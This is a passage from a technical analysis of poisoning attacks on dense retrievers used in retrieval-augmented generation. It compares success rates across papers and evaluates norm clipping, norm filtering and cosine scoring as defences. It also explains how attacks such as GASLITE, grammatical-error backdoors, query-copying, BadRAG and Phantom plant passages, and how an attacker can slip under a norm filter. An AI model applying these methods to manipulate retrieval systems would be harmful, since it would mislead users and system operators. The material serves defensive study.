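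The rerun broadly confirms the original results except for Contriever-MS. With one planted passage on Natural Questions, Zhong and colleagues reported 0.5%, while Li and colleagues measured an average of 48.4% over five runs. With 50 passages on MS MARCO, the figures were 34.9% and 95.3%, though the 50-passage rerun was done only once. Li and colleagues suspect a typing error in the original paper and got no reply when they wrote to ask. But the rerun gave higher figures for Contriever-MS in all six combinations of collection and number of passages, which a single wrong digit can't explain, so some difference in the original set-up seems more likely. The higher figures are safer to use because Li and colleagues' faster version of the attack also reached 95.4% and 90.7% with 50 passages, averaged over five runs.

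These corrected figures strengthen the case that the Contriever family is unusual. Both Contriever models exceed 95% in the rerun on both collections, and none of the other three models exceeds 35%. The pattern also held in Li and colleagues' query-free attack, which planted about one passage in ArguAna and six in FiQA, a collection of financial questions and answers. The attack succeeded for more than 80% of queries on both Contriever models but had minimal effect on DPR and Dragon+.

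Success rates from different papers are not directly comparable, even for the same model and method. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran Zhong and colleagues' attack on Contriever with 100 passages on MS MARCO and measured a success rate of only 4.4%, slightly below the 5.1% they found for ANCE. They counted successes in the top 10 instead of the top 20, inserted the passages as text, and required each one to carry a fixed message. The fixed message alone can greatly reduce success. When Zhong and colleagues tested a fixed opening sentence on Natural Questions, it cut the success rate on Contriever from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten. Contriever is therefore extremely vulnerable only when the attack is strong enough or has enough freedom to choose its tokens.

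### Retrievers built on language models

*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, from April 2026, covers six retrievers built on large language models and two older-style encoders. Only Contriever uses a dot product, and the model listed under that name is the version fine-tuned on MS MARCO. The table gives top-20 success for the HotFlip attack with 50 planted passages. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article.

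| Retriever | Parameters | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever-MS | 110 million | 94.8 | 89.3 | 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 561 million | 21.2 | 6.1 | 55.0 |
| Linq | 7 billion | 14.8 | 0.7 | 43.8 |
| ReasonEmbed | 8 billion | 11.9 | 10.1 | 24.1 |
| DIVER | 4 billion | 20.7 | 8.4 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 5.2 | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| ReasonIR | 8 billion | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
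| GTE | 7 billion | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The paper attributes Contriever's result to its dot-product scoring, which rewards long vectors. The comparison alone cannot confirm this, because Contriever is the only dot-product model and also differs from the others in other ways. It is the smallest of the eight, one of only two that do not start from a large language model, and a member of a family that had already proved unusually easy to poison. A second dot-product retriever, such as ANCE or Dragon+, would have made the test more informative.

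The cosine retrievers again differ widely among themselves, from 0% to 55% on HotpotQA. Training for difficult reasoning tasks does not explain the differences, since ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed all have such training but only ReasonIR consistently resists the attack.

GTE's 0% attack success rate has not been explained so far, and its developers have not published the details of its training. Unlike most retrievers built on language models, GTE uses bidirectional attention, but adding this to Qwen3 in a small experiment did not make it consistently more robust. HotFlip needs useful gradients to find better words, so the 0% could also mean that its search failed on GTE, not that no effective passage exists.

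### Why two tests of Qwen3 give different answers

Ben-Tov and Sharif also ran GASLITE on Qwen3-Embedding, which looks much less secure in their results than in the 2026 test. Ten passages on one subject succeeded for 43.0% of unseen queries, compared with 0.3% to 11% in the 2026 test, even though that test gave the attacker several advantages, including five times as many passages and a list of 20 results instead of ten. Ben-Tov and Sharif describe the model as about as susceptible as the average encoder in their main comparison. That somewhat overstates its susceptibility, since the nine encoders average 64% and the five cosine encoders average 52%.

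The breadth of the queries probably accounts for much of the gap. The 2026 test targeted all the questions in a large, varied dataset, whereas Ben-Tov and Sharif targeted one subject at a time. In their main comparison, widening the target in the same way cut average success on the five cosine retrievers from 52% to 7%, even though the attacker planted 100 passages instead of ten. If success on Qwen3 fell in the same proportion, it would drop from 43% to about 5%, which is within the range of the 2026 results. This check is rough because the ratio differs from model to model. Success on Qwen3 also varied between single subjects, from 74% for Harry Potter to 26% for the iPhone.

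GASLITE's stronger search is also a factor. When Ben-Tov and Sharif tested the five cosine retrievers with one planted passage per subject, HotFlip succeeded for 9% of queries on average and GASLITE for 26%. Some of that gap arises because HotFlip's tokens change when the passage is converted to text, so it could be smaller in a test that feeds the tokens directly to the retriever.

Finally, Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked the version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, while the main 2026 comparison used the one with 8 billion. The 2026 paper also tested the smaller version and found 25.1% success on HotpotQA, against 11.0% for the larger one. Size therefore explains part of the difference, but 25.1% is still well below 43%.

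Ben-Tov and Sharif's figure is the better guide for an operator worried about attacks on a single person, product or topic, because the 2026 figures come from a weaker search with a much broader target. Ben-Tov and Sharif did not attack the GTE model that scored 0%, so its resistance to a stronger search on a single subject is unknown. They did attack GTE-ModernBERT and succeeded for 53% of queries, but that is a different and much smaller model.

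## Clipping embedding norms

Zhong and colleagues proposed countering norm inflation by shortening every passage embedding that exceeds a fixed length, without changing its direction. An operator can do this without retraining the retriever or deleting any text. In the one published test, on Contriever, clipping cut the attack success rate from 99.4% to below 1% and lowered accuracy by a few points. But the search that produced the planted passages in that test did not account for the limit, so an operator should expect less protection against an attacker who knows about it.

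### How clipping works

The operator first chooses a limit, α. The retriever embeds each passage as usual, and the indexing software computes the norm of the resulting vector p and stores this vector in its place:

p_clip = p × min(||p||, α) / ||p||

If the norm is at most α, the fraction is 1 and the vector does not change. If the norm is above α, the fraction is α / ||p|| and the stored vector has norm α. With α = 1.75, for example, a vector of norm 3.5 shrinks to half its length.

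The preprint by Zhong and colleagues prints this fraction upside down, with the norm on top and the minimum below. Code that used the printed formula would stretch the vector of norm 3.5 to a norm of 7 and make the attack stronger. The error seems confined to the formula, because the paper treats a limit close to zero as equivalent to cosine similarity, which is true only of the corrected form, and the attack success rates it reports fall as the limit is lowered.

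After clipping, the score of a passage at angle θ to the query is

q · p_clip = ||q|| min(||p||, α) cos θ

Clipping doesn't change the dot-product scores of passages whose embedding norms are below α, but it ranks passages with norms above α relative to one another by cosine similarity alone. It has no effect if α is above the largest norm in the collection, and it produces the cosine ranking if α is below the smallest, because every stored vector then has the same norm. Queries need no clipping because a query's norm doesn't affect the order of its results.

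### The test on Contriever

Zhong and colleagues tested clipping on Contriever with Natural Questions, whose collection has about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. They based the limits on the norms they had measured for ordinary and adversarial passages. The success rate without clipping matches that of their main experiment with 50 planted passages, so the test presumably used those passages. Accuracy is top-20 retrieval accuracy without an attack, in per cent, and attack success is also measured over the top 20 results.

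| Limit α | Attack success rate | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 99.4 | 56.7 |
| 2.25 | 7.2 | 52.4 |
| 2.00 | 3.2 | 52.6 |
| 1.75 | 0.6 | 53.4 |
| 1.50 | 0.2 | 52.2 |
| Close to 0 (cosine ranking) | 0.0 | 49.8 |

The paper describes the result for α = 1.75 as a 99.4% reduction in attack success with a 6% loss of retrieval performance. Both figures are relative changes. Attack success fell from 99.4% without clipping to 0.6%, a drop of 98.8 percentage points, or 99.4% of its starting value. (The two 99.4% figures match by coincidence.) Accuracy fell from 56.7% to 53.4%, a drop of 3.3 points, or 5.8% of its starting value. Across the 3,452 test questions, clipping reduced the number with planted passages in the top 20 from about 3,430 to about 21, and the retriever got about 114 fewer questions right.

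These two numbers measure different kinds of harm. When a planted passage reaches the top 20, the right passage may still be in the list, but a loss of accuracy means that the right passage has dropped out. The accuracy loss also occurs whether or not anyone attacks. Accuracy figures during an attack would have made the trade-off easier to judge, but Zhong and colleagues do not report them.

The results for the limit of 1.75 may slightly overstate how well the defence would work on new questions. That limit had the highest accuracy of those tried, and the paper mentions no separate set of questions for choosing it. Any such effect is small compared with the fall in attack success, since even the loosest limit reduced attack success to 7.2%.

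### Why accuracy does not fall steadily

Clipping at 2.25, the loosest limit, lowers accuracy by 4.3 points, and switching to cosine lowers it by only 2.6 points more. Accuracy rises by a point, or about 35 questions, as the limit tightens from 2.25 to 1.75, although one would expect tighter limits to reduce it. The paper does not explain either pattern.

The scoring formula allows accuracy to fall and then partly recover as the limit α is lowered. If a right passage and a wrong one both have positive cosines to the query, their order can change at most once, from the dot-product order to the cosine order. A right passage that was ahead because of its larger norm loses its place when α gets low enough, while one that was behind a less aligned passage with a larger norm moves ahead. Accuracy will fall and then partly recover if most of the losses happen above 2.25 and many of the gains happen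 between 2.25 and 1.75. That would fit with Feng and Watanabe's argument that a passage's norm can carry information about relevance, because the genuine passages with the largest norms would then often be right answers. Nobody has checked whether this happened on Natural Questions.

By contrast, lowering the norm limit α cannot increase attack success if the planted passages' embeddings have norms above α before clipping. Clipping then gives them all a norm of α, so lowering α shrinks them by at least as large a proportion as it shrinks any genuine passage's embedding.

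An operator would have little reason to pick 2.25 or 2.00 from these six settings, because both are worse than 1.75 in both columns. Going from 1.75 to 1.50 lowers attack success by 0.4 points but also lowers accuracy by 1.2 points.

### What a planted passage still gains at the limit

Clipping limits the advantage of a large norm but doesn't remove it. Every planted passage whose norm exceeds α is scaled down to α, which is still the largest norm possible in the clipped index, and many genuine passages have smaller norms.

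Suppose that norms are clipped at α = 1.75 and the query has norm 1. A genuine passage has a norm of 1.50 and a cosine of 0.70 with the query, so it scores 1.05. A planted passage has a cosine of 0.62 and a norm of 8.51, the average that Li and colleagues measured for adversarial passages on Contriever. It scores 5.28 before clipping and 1.75 × 0.62, or 1.09, after clipping, so it ranks above the genuine passage in both cases. Under cosine similarity it would rank below the genuine passage, with 0.62 against 0.70.

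Clipping still makes the attacker's task much harder, raising the cosine that the planted passage needs to match this genuine passage from 0.12 to 0.60. In general, a planted passage whose norm equals the limit α matches a genuine passage of norm ||g|| if its cosine is at least min(||g||, α) / α of the genuine passage's cosine. The next table gives that fraction for some of the limits in the Contriever test. The norm of 1.69 is the average for ordinary passages in ArguAna.

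| Norm of the genuine passage | α = 2.25 | α = 1.75 | α = 1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 1.50 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 1.69 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 2.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At α = 2.25, a planted passage can match the score of an average genuine passage with three quarters of its cosine. At α = 1.75, it needs almost as much cosine as an average passage, though still considerably less than a genuine passage with a short vector. The planted passage mainly competes with the passages that rank near the top for a given query. Under a dot product, those are likely to have larger norms than average, so the attacker's advantage over them is probably smaller than the average norm suggests.

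### What the test cannot show

Zhong and colleagues optimised their passages against unclipped scores and clipped the embeddings afterwards. Part of the optimisation had gone into increasing the embeddings' norms, and clipping removed that gain. An attacker who expects clipping can run the same search on the clipped score. Once a passage embedding's norm exceeds α, increasing it further doesn't raise the score, so the search can make progress only by turning the embedding towards the queries, as it must against a cosine retriever.

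In the bottom row of the results, the passages succeeded for 0.0% of questions under cosine ranking, but Ben-Tov and Sharif poisoned all five of their cosine retrievers with passages optimised for cosine. The 0.0% therefore measures how badly passages built for one scoring rule do under another, and is little evidence of how well Contriever would resist passages built for cosine.

Clipping at a moderate limit α cannot do better than cosine ranking against a given set of planted passages with large embedding norms. If such a passage outranks a genuine one on cosine, it also does so after clipping, because its norm is then exactly α and the genuine passage's is at most α. An operator who wants a lower bound on what an informed attacker could achieve against clipped Contriever could start by attacking the same model with cosine scoring. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested removing passages with large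 norms instead of clipping them, and got past that defence by penalising the norm during the search.

Contriever was also the most favourable model for testing clipping, because its adversarial embeddings were about five times as long as ordinary ones. With Dragon+, shortening an adversarial embedding of average length to the ordinary average would lower its score by only 7%. ANCE's scores are so close together that even a small reduction might change the ranking noticeably, but no one has tested clipping on it. Clipping has no effect on retrievers that use cosine similarity, which ignores embedding length.

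The clipping test covers only one model and one collection. Zhong and colleagues also put the same 50 passages, crafted from Natural Questions, into eight other collections, including financial questions, scientific papers and COVID-19 research. The passages reached the top 20 for between 69.6% and 100% of queries, but Zhong and colleagues did not repeat the clipping test there. A limit of 1.75 might work as well in those collections, but the norms of ordinary passages could differ from those in Wikipedia, and so could the loss of accuracy.

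Zhong and colleagues warn that vector norms may be less revealing in two other situations. One is an attack on a narrower group of queries, where a passage can align closely with its targets and so depends less on a large norm. The other is a retriever with a more elaborate scoring method, such as ColBERT, which keeps several vectors for each text and adds up the best matches between the query's vectors and the passage's. Fifty adversarial passages of 50 tokens reached ColBERT's top 20 for 11.5% of questions, and passages of 250 tokens did so for 20.1%. A limit on the norm of a single passage vector does not carry over directly to ColBERT, because each passage has several vectors.

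A norm limit would do little against planted passages whose embeddings have ordinary norms. *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) describes an attack that uses such passages and tampers with the retriever as well as the corpus. The planted passages contain grammatical errors, and their norms are hard to tell from those of clean passages. The attack's top-10 success rate was 15.9% with the tampered Contriever, compared with 3.5% with the untampered model.

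There appears to be no later published test of clipping, and it is unclear whether any production system uses it. The nearest later experiment is in *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), a study of poisoning in retrieval-augmented generation. As a control, the study scaled all vectors to the same length instead of clipping them, and tested the system on questions from HotpotQA. With five planted passages, the system still gave the attacker's chosen answer at a high rate.

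### Choosing and applying a limit

A norm limit has to be set separately for each model, because embedding norms differ between models. A limit of 1.75 would almost certainly be below the norm of every Dragon+ passage, so clipping would give all passages the same norm and the index would rank them by cosine similarity. An operator therefore has to measure the norms of ordinary passages before setting a limit, and again after fine-tuning or replacing the model.

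The Contriever results suggest setting α low enough to clip some genuine passages, rather than just above the largest genuine norm. The best limit, 1.75, is close to the ArguAna average of 1.69, so if Wikipedia norms are similar, it clips a large share of the genuine collection. This is acceptable because clipped passages remain searchable, whereas a filter with the same threshold would delete them.

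If outsiders can already edit the collection, its longest vector may belong to an attacker, so a percentile of the norms is a safer starting limit than the maximum. A single planted passage can set the maximum, but fifty make up only about 0.002% of the Natural Questions collection, too few to move the 99th percentile noticeably. The operator can then try several limits from that percentile down towards the average norm, measuring accuracy on questions with known answers and attack success with passages optimised against the clipped score. Accuracy may not fall steadily as the limit drops, so testing only the two ends of the range could miss the best setting.

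These measurements should use vectors produced by the same process as those in the live index. In its main experiments, *Prevented is Not Protected* encoded ordinary passages at a maximum of 128 tokens and planted ones at 512. According to the paper, this difference alone could make the planted passages easier to detect by their norms, and it added a control with the same maximum for both. An operator who measures norms on short extracts and then indexes long documents could set a limit that fits neither.

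An operator can clip an existing collection without embedding the text again, because the calculation uses only the stored vectors. Every new or edited passage must also be clipped before it enters the index. If any route into the index skips this step, an attacker who uses that route is better off than before, because the attacker's passage keeps its full norm and is ranked against clipped vectors. The software should also record each passage's original norm, which can't be recovered from a clipped vector. Without that record, the operator can't raise the limit later or find out which passages had unusually large norms.

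## Filtering by norm, and attacks that stay under the limit

Norm filtering keeps passages with unusually long embeddings out of the index, whereas clipping shortens the embeddings and leaves the passages searchable. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a filter on Contriever-MS, and it caught the standard GASLITE passages, which otherwise reached the top 10 for about 99.9% of queries on a subject. When they modified the attack to produce embeddings with smaller norms, it succeeded for 9.6% of queries despite the filter. Other attacks do not rely on long embeddings, so a norm filter is a poor defence against them.

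### What a filter costs

The operator sets a threshold, τ, and the indexing software admits a passage only if its embedding p satisfies ||p|| ≤ τ. The operator can delete the rejected passages or quarantine them until someone has read them.

At the same limit, a filter is harsher than clipping on both planted and genuine passages. With a limit of 2, a filter removes a planted passage with a norm of 3 from every search, while clipping leaves it in the index with two thirds of its former score. The filter also removes a genuine passage with a norm of 2.1, even from searches for which it is the only right answer, while clipping lowers its score by only 5%. Neither defence affects a passage with a norm of 1.9.

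Planted passages are so rare that even a low rate of false positives removes far more genuine text than planted text. In MS MARCO, with its 8.8 million passages, the cost of different thresholds would be roughly as follows:

| Threshold | Genuine passages removed |
|---|---|
| Highest ordinary norm | 0 |
| 99.99th percentile | 880 |
| 99.9th percentile | 8,800 |
| 99th percentile | 88,000 |

If a threshold at the 99th percentile caught ten planted passages, it would also remove about 8,800 genuine passages for each planted one. Quarantining passages makes wrong removals reversible, but someone has to read what was quarantined. Reading the 8,800 passages above the 99.9th percentile would take about 147 hours at one passage a minute.

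Ben-Tov and Sharif set the threshold at the highest norm among ordinary passages, so the filter removes no genuine passage from that collection. It should also rarely remove new passages that resemble the old ones, since the chance that the next one has a higher norm than all 8.8 million before it is about one in 8.8 million. The filter could remove genuine text of other kinds more often. With Contriever's averaging, short texts tend to have higher norms, so one-line entries might exceed a threshold measured on full paragraphs.

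As with clipping, a single planted passage can set the maximum if it gets in before the operator measures the norms. The maximum can only rise as a collection grows, so the filter becomes looser in larger collections even if nobody has tampered with them.

### The test on Contriever-MS

The test used the one-subject setting, with ten passages planted in MS MARCO. The standard attack still produced embeddings with norms large enough for the filter to catch, despite Zhong and colleagues' warning about attacks on narrow groups of queries.

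Ben-Tov and Sharif then assumed that the attacker knows about the filter. They subtracted from the attacker's objective a penalty that grows with the passage's norm. A new token that lengthens the vector now helps only if it raises the score by more than it raises the penalty. A heavier penalty produces shorter vectors but leaves the search less freedom to raise the score.

Success fell sharply once the penalty pushed norms below about 2, close to the top of the ordinary range. The attack therefore weakens at about the point where its passages begin to pass the filter. On Contriever-MS, an operator can use the filter to weaken the attack in this way without discarding any genuine passages.

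The query about Hopalong Cassidy's horse shows why the fall can be so steep. The query has a norm of about 1.53, and the best genuine answer scores 1.97. To match that answer, a planted passage needs the following cosine with the query:

| Norm of the planted passage | Cosine needed |
|---|---|
| 2.8 | 0.46 |
| 2.0 | 0.64 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 |
| Below 1.28 | Impossible |

In an attack on a whole subject, one passage has to reach cosines like these for many different queries at once.

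A planted passage can fail in this test because its norm is still too high and the filter removes it, or because it passes the filter but ranks too low. The 9.6% figure does not show how many failed for each reason. Another version of Ben-Tov and Sharif's paper reports that the penalised attack mostly failed to achieve low norms, which suggests that the filter still caught many of its passages.

Ben-Tov and Sharif contrast the 9.6% with about 0% for earlier attacks. They did not test those attacks against the filter, arguing that the adapted GASLITE does better even when the earlier attacks face no defence. This is doubtful for Contriever-MS, where a single HotFlip passage succeeded for 27.5% of queries on average without a filter, although results varied enormously between subjects. The 0% makes more sense as an estimate of what HotFlip would achieve after filtering, since its passages also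 have embeddings with large norms on Contriever.

### How much protection the 9.6% represents

The filter cut the attack's success by about nine tenths without discarding any genuine passages. The attack is still a problem for anyone whose name or product is targeted, because ten passages among 8.8 million reached the first page of results for almost one in ten queries on the subject.

The 9.6% success rate is probably not the most an attacker can achieve. Ben-Tov and Sharif expect later work to improve the trade-off between norm and success, and other results in their paper support this. If 9.6% were the limit, filtered Contriever-MS would be harder to poison than any of the five cosine retrievers in their main comparison, even though length doesn't help an attacker on those models. The lowest success rate among those five was 26.5% with ten passages. Contriever-MS may have directions that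 are unusually hard to reach, but more likely the penalised search did not find the best passages available to it. The penalty applies at every norm, including norms that the filter allows, so the search may have given up some score unnecessarily.

The test also fixed the number of passages at ten. A filter limits the norm of each passage but not how many an attacker can plant, and planting more passages made attacks more successful in the paper's other experiments.

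The GASLITE paper also tests a filter on E5 that removes text to which a language model assigns low probability. GASLITE variants with more natural wording kept most of their success. Staying under the norm limit therefore seems to reduce an attack's success more than evading this filter does, although the two filters were tested on different retrievers. Contriever-MS passages that had to pass both would presumably do worse than 9.6%, but the paper tests each filter separately.

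### A simulated attack with ordinary norms

Ben-Tov and Sharif consider a hypothetical attack that places vectors directly instead of searching for words. It shows how much an attacker could achieve within the ordinary range of norms, because its vectors for dot-product retrievers have norms at the 99th percentile for ordinary passages.

A filter set at the highest ordinary norm would let all of these vectors through. To catch them, the operator would have to lower the threshold until the filter removed at least 1% of the genuine collection.

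The table compares the success rates, in per cent, of 100 such vectors and 100 real GASLITE passages on Contriever-MS. Both attacks targeted general queries, and the real passages had no norm limit.

| Collection | Results counted | Simulated vectors, limited norm | Real passages, unlimited norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | Top 10 | 62.0 | 53.9 |
| MS MARCO | Top 100 | 94.1 | 79.3 |
| Natural Questions | Top 10 | 73.5 | 73.1 |
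| Natural Questions | Top 100 | 96.8 | 90.1 |

The simulated vectors match or beat the real passages in every row. For broad targets on this model, a vector with an ideal direction and an ordinary norm works at least as well as one with a direction that text can reach and an unlimited norm. In attacks on a single subject, the real passages did better.

The 62.0% is not directly comparable with the 9.6%, because the simulation used 100 vectors against general queries, while the filter test used ten passages against one subject. The simulation also required no text, and there may be no sequence of words that produces its vectors. The 62.0% is not a strict upper limit either, because a different division of the queries might work better.

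Still, the simulation suggests that the penalised attack struggled to find text whose embedding points in the right direction without becoming long, since the norm limit itself leaves room for a very successful vector. On the five cosine retrievers, where only direction matters, real passages achieved between 20% and 72% of the simulated success on general queries. If the same proportions held for Contriever-MS under a norm filter, 100 passages would succeed for between 12% and 45% of general queries. This projection from other models is rough, but it is another reason to expect stronger attacks than the one in the filter test.

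### A retriever trained to favour planted passages

An attacker who can tamper with the retriever's training has less need for long vectors. *Whispers in Grammars* (Long, Deng et al., 2024) describes such an attack on DPR and Contriever. The discussion of clipping mentioned the same backdoor attack, citing a version of the paper with a different title.

The attacker inserts grammatical errors into some training questions and the passages that answer them (20% of the training examples in the main experiment). Each question keeps its correct answer, so the data still looks properly labelled. Training pulls matching questions and passages together, and the retriever also learns to associate errors in questions with errors in passages. The attacker then plants passages with similar errors in the searched collection. A user who makes a grammatical mistake is more likely to get one of them.

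Long and colleagues planted 10,000 passages among the 21 million in DPR's Wikipedia collection. Across five sets of questions, a planted passage reached the top 10 for 14% to 61% of questions with errors, but for at most 2.2% of questions without errors. An operator who tested the system with clean questions would therefore see little sign of the attack.

The planted passages in the main experiment were ordinary Wikipedia text with a few altered words. No search had selected those words to maximise a dot product, so there is no obvious reason for the embeddings to become long, which is the side effect of optimisation that a norm filter is meant to detect. The attack gains its advantage from how the altered model matches queries to passages.

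Long and colleagues compared the norms of the altered passages with those of 210,000 Wikipedia passages and found the two groups hard to tell apart. The evidence is limited because they compared distributions and did not report how many passages a particular threshold would catch. A filter on the retriever's index would use only the retriever's norms, but their description leaves it unclear whether the norms they compared came from the retriever or from GPT-2, a language model they used to measure how natural the passages looked.

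Rephrasing the queries worked much better. When ChatGPT rewrote the questions to remove their errors, in a test on a smaller collection, the attack's top-10 success fell from 8.7% to 0.2%. Long and colleagues consider this impractical as a general defence because developers would have to anticipate the attack, and rewriting can change a question's meaning. An operator can also avoid this particular attack by using a retriever trained on data that nobody has tampered with.

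### Passages that contain the expected query

An attacker who can predict a query can copy it into a passage and add a message, without tampering with the model or using gradients. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests on known queries, passages made this way reached the top 10 for 59% of queries on Contriever-MS and ranked first for 14%. On Contriever, they reached the top 10 for 96% and ranked first for 59%.

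Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, studied the method in medical search. They put the attacker's text after the expected question, then checked whether the resulting passage ranked in the top two results for that question. They tested 225 combinations of five sets of medical questions, three collections, three retrievers and five kinds of planted text, including false diagnoses and personal information. Success rates were high for most combinations. In a typical case, using a collection of medical textbooks and the biomedical retriever MedCPT, the rate was 78%.

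They explain the result with a pattern that they call orthogonal augmentation. Let f(q) be the embedding of the query and f(q + t) the embedding of the query followed by the attacker's text t. When the query and the added text have nearly perpendicular embeddings, adding the text tends to move the vector at right angles to the query. If δ is that movement, then

f(q + t) = f(q) + δ, with f(q) · δ = 0

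and the passage's score for the query is

f(q) · f(q + t) = ||f(q)||² + f(q) · δ = ||f(q)||²

Under a dot product, the added text cancels out of the score, so the planted passage scores as highly as an exact copy of the query, however far δ moves the vector. Genuine answers often lie some distance from the question, so they tend to score lower.

The norm of the planted passage is √(||f(q)||² + ||δ||²), which can easily stay within the ordinary range. In the Hopalong Cassidy example, the query scores higher against itself than the best genuine answer does, so a passage that followed the pattern exactly would rank first. It would also pass a filter with a threshold of 2 if ||δ|| were below 1.28. Real passages follow the pattern only approximately, which is one reason copying the query doesn't always work.

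Such passages sometimes have unusual norms. Xian and colleagues report that checking norms detected fewer than half of the planted passages with MedCPT but over 95% with Contriever, which they attribute to Contriever's norms varying with text length. A filter that works for this reason detects unusual length, so it would also flag genuine passages of that length, and an attacker could probably avoid it by writing a passage of ordinary length. Xian and colleagues propose a different detector that accounts for the distribution of clean embeddings.

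Tamber and Lin, in *Illusions of Relevance*, show that an attacker without access to a system's internals can promote arbitrary text by adding query terms to it. They also insert arbitrary sentences into passages that are already relevant. Such a passage starts with a genuine text's embedding, so a short insertion leaves little for a norm filter to detect. Both methods also worked against rerankers and language models used to judge relevance, so reranking may not remove passages that the filter misses.

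A more direct check is to look for the user's query in the retrieved text. *CamoDocs* (2026) argues that genuine documents rarely repeat a user's exact words, since people can ask for the same information in many ways. It reports that, without an attack, the check had a negligible effect on answer accuracy on HotpotQA and Natural Questions. On MS MARCO, accuracy fell by 2.5 to 3.3 percentage points, perhaps because some web pages print a common question above its answer.

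That variety in wording also limits the check. When Xian and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions after planting the passages, the attack still succeeded about 80% of the time in most cases. A search for exact copies would miss many of these passages, and a looser search would flag more genuine text. The check also needs the user's query, so it can only screen results at search time, not clean the collection beforehand.

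## Replacing the dot product with cosine similarity or distance

Clipping and filtering affect only passages with unusually long embeddings. An operator can go further by dividing every passage embedding by its norm before storing it. All stored vectors then have length 1, and the dot product of a query q with a passage p becomes ||q|| cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so an attacker cannot raise a passage's score by making its embedding longer. On Contriever, switching from the dot product to cosine cut one attack's success rate from 97% to zero, but most other attacks in the same benchmark succeeded about as often as before. The switch can also lower accuracy, especially if the model learned to use norms in training.

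### How the three measures treat length

Euclidean distance, the third common way to compare vectors, ranks the nearest passage first. The squared distance between a query and a passage is

||q − p||² = ||q||² + ||p||² − 2 ||q|| ||p|| cos θ

At a fixed angle, this is a quadratic in ||p||. Its derivative, 2||p|| − 2||q|| cos θ, is zero at

||p|| = ||q|| cos θ

If the cosine of the angle θ between a passage and the query q is positive, the passage gets closer to the query as its norm grows to ||q|| cos θ, then moves away as the norm grows further. At that norm, the distance is ||q|| sin θ. If the cosine is zero or negative, the distance is smallest when the norm is zero.

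Passage B from the earlier example has a cosine of 0.60 with the query (1, 0). The table shows what happens when B's norm changes but its direction does not.

| Norm of B | Dot product | Cosine | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 2.5 | 1.50 | 0.60 | 2.06 |

Passage A has a dot product of 0.96 with the query and a Euclidean distance of 0.28 from it. Passage B ranks above A under the dot product if the norm of B's embedding is large enough, but no norm puts B above A under cosine similarity or Euclidean distance.

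Euclidean distance therefore penalises the long vectors that attacks on Contriever produce. Suppose a query has a norm of 1.5 and a planted passage points in the same direction. If the passage has a norm of 8.51, the average for adversarial passages on ArguAna, it is 7.01 from the query. An ordinary passage with a norm of 1.69 that is perpendicular to the query, and so presumably irrelevant, is 2.26 away and ranks higher.

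Unnormalised Euclidean distance can favour short vectors. The average squared distance from a passage vector p to a set of queries equals ||p − m||² plus a constant, where m is the queries' centroid, so an attacker minimises it by placing p at the centroid. For 100 perpendicular queries of norm 1, the centroid has a norm of 0.1, a cosine of 0.1 with each query and a distance of 0.995 from each. A genuine passage of norm 1 that has a cosine of 0.4 with a query is 1.10 away from it, so it ranks below the centroid under Euclidean distance but above it under cosine.

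This weakness matters only if the encoder can produce such short vectors. A final layer normalisation step would largely prevent that, but averaging token vectors might allow it. No published attack appears to target a text retriever that ranks by unnormalised Euclidean distance.

Normalising the passages removes both problems, and the dot product, cosine and Euclidean distance then give the same ranking, even if the queries keep their own norms. If every passage has norm 1, the squared distance is ||q||² + 1 − 2||q|| cos θ, which falls as the cosine rises. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) describes a typical set-up, in which BGE-M3 scales each vector to length 1 and the search code computes a dot product.

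### The same attacks under both scores

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, kept the retriever fixed and changed only the similarity score. They ran 13 attacks on a system that retrieved five texts with Contriever and passed them to GPT-4o-mini, using 100 target queries for each type of attack.

Two of the attacks, BadRAG and Phantom, did far better under the dot product. In both, the attacker picks a trigger phrase, such as a company's name, and tries to make the system answer "I don't know" to any question that contains it. The attacker uses the retriever's weights to make the planted text similar to questions with the trigger but not to other questions. The two attacks differ mainly in the loss function they use.

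This benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the system gives the attacker's chosen answer, so retrieving a planted text is not enough. A separate F1 score measures retrieval by combining the share of the top five results that are planted with the share of planted texts that reach the top five.

| Attack | Collection | Success, cosine (%) | Success, dot product (%) | F1, cosine | F1, dot product |
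|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAG | Natural Questions | 35 | 81 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| BadRAG | HotpotQA | 30 | 77 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| BadRAG | MS MARCO | 6 | 72 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Phantom | Natural Questions | 0 | 97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Phantom | HotpotQA | 0 | 97 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Phantom | MS MARCO | 0 | 97 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

The F1 scores imply five planted texts per query, since a score of 1.00 with five results requires exactly five. F1 is therefore the planted share of the top five. On Natural Questions, BadRAG filled an average of 1.9 of the five places under cosine and 3.6 under the dot product. Phantom filled none under cosine and almost all five under the dot product.

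F1 is a safer measure than the success rate, because a system can refuse to answer without having retrieved any planted text. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Contriever with ANCE, both attacks appeared to succeed for 35% of queries on Natural Questions, but their F1 scores were 0.00. The trigger phrase often made the system answer "I don't know". The testers had excluded queries that produced this answer without an attack, but another retriever returns different texts, which may cause such refusals again.

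### Why most of the other attacks barely changed

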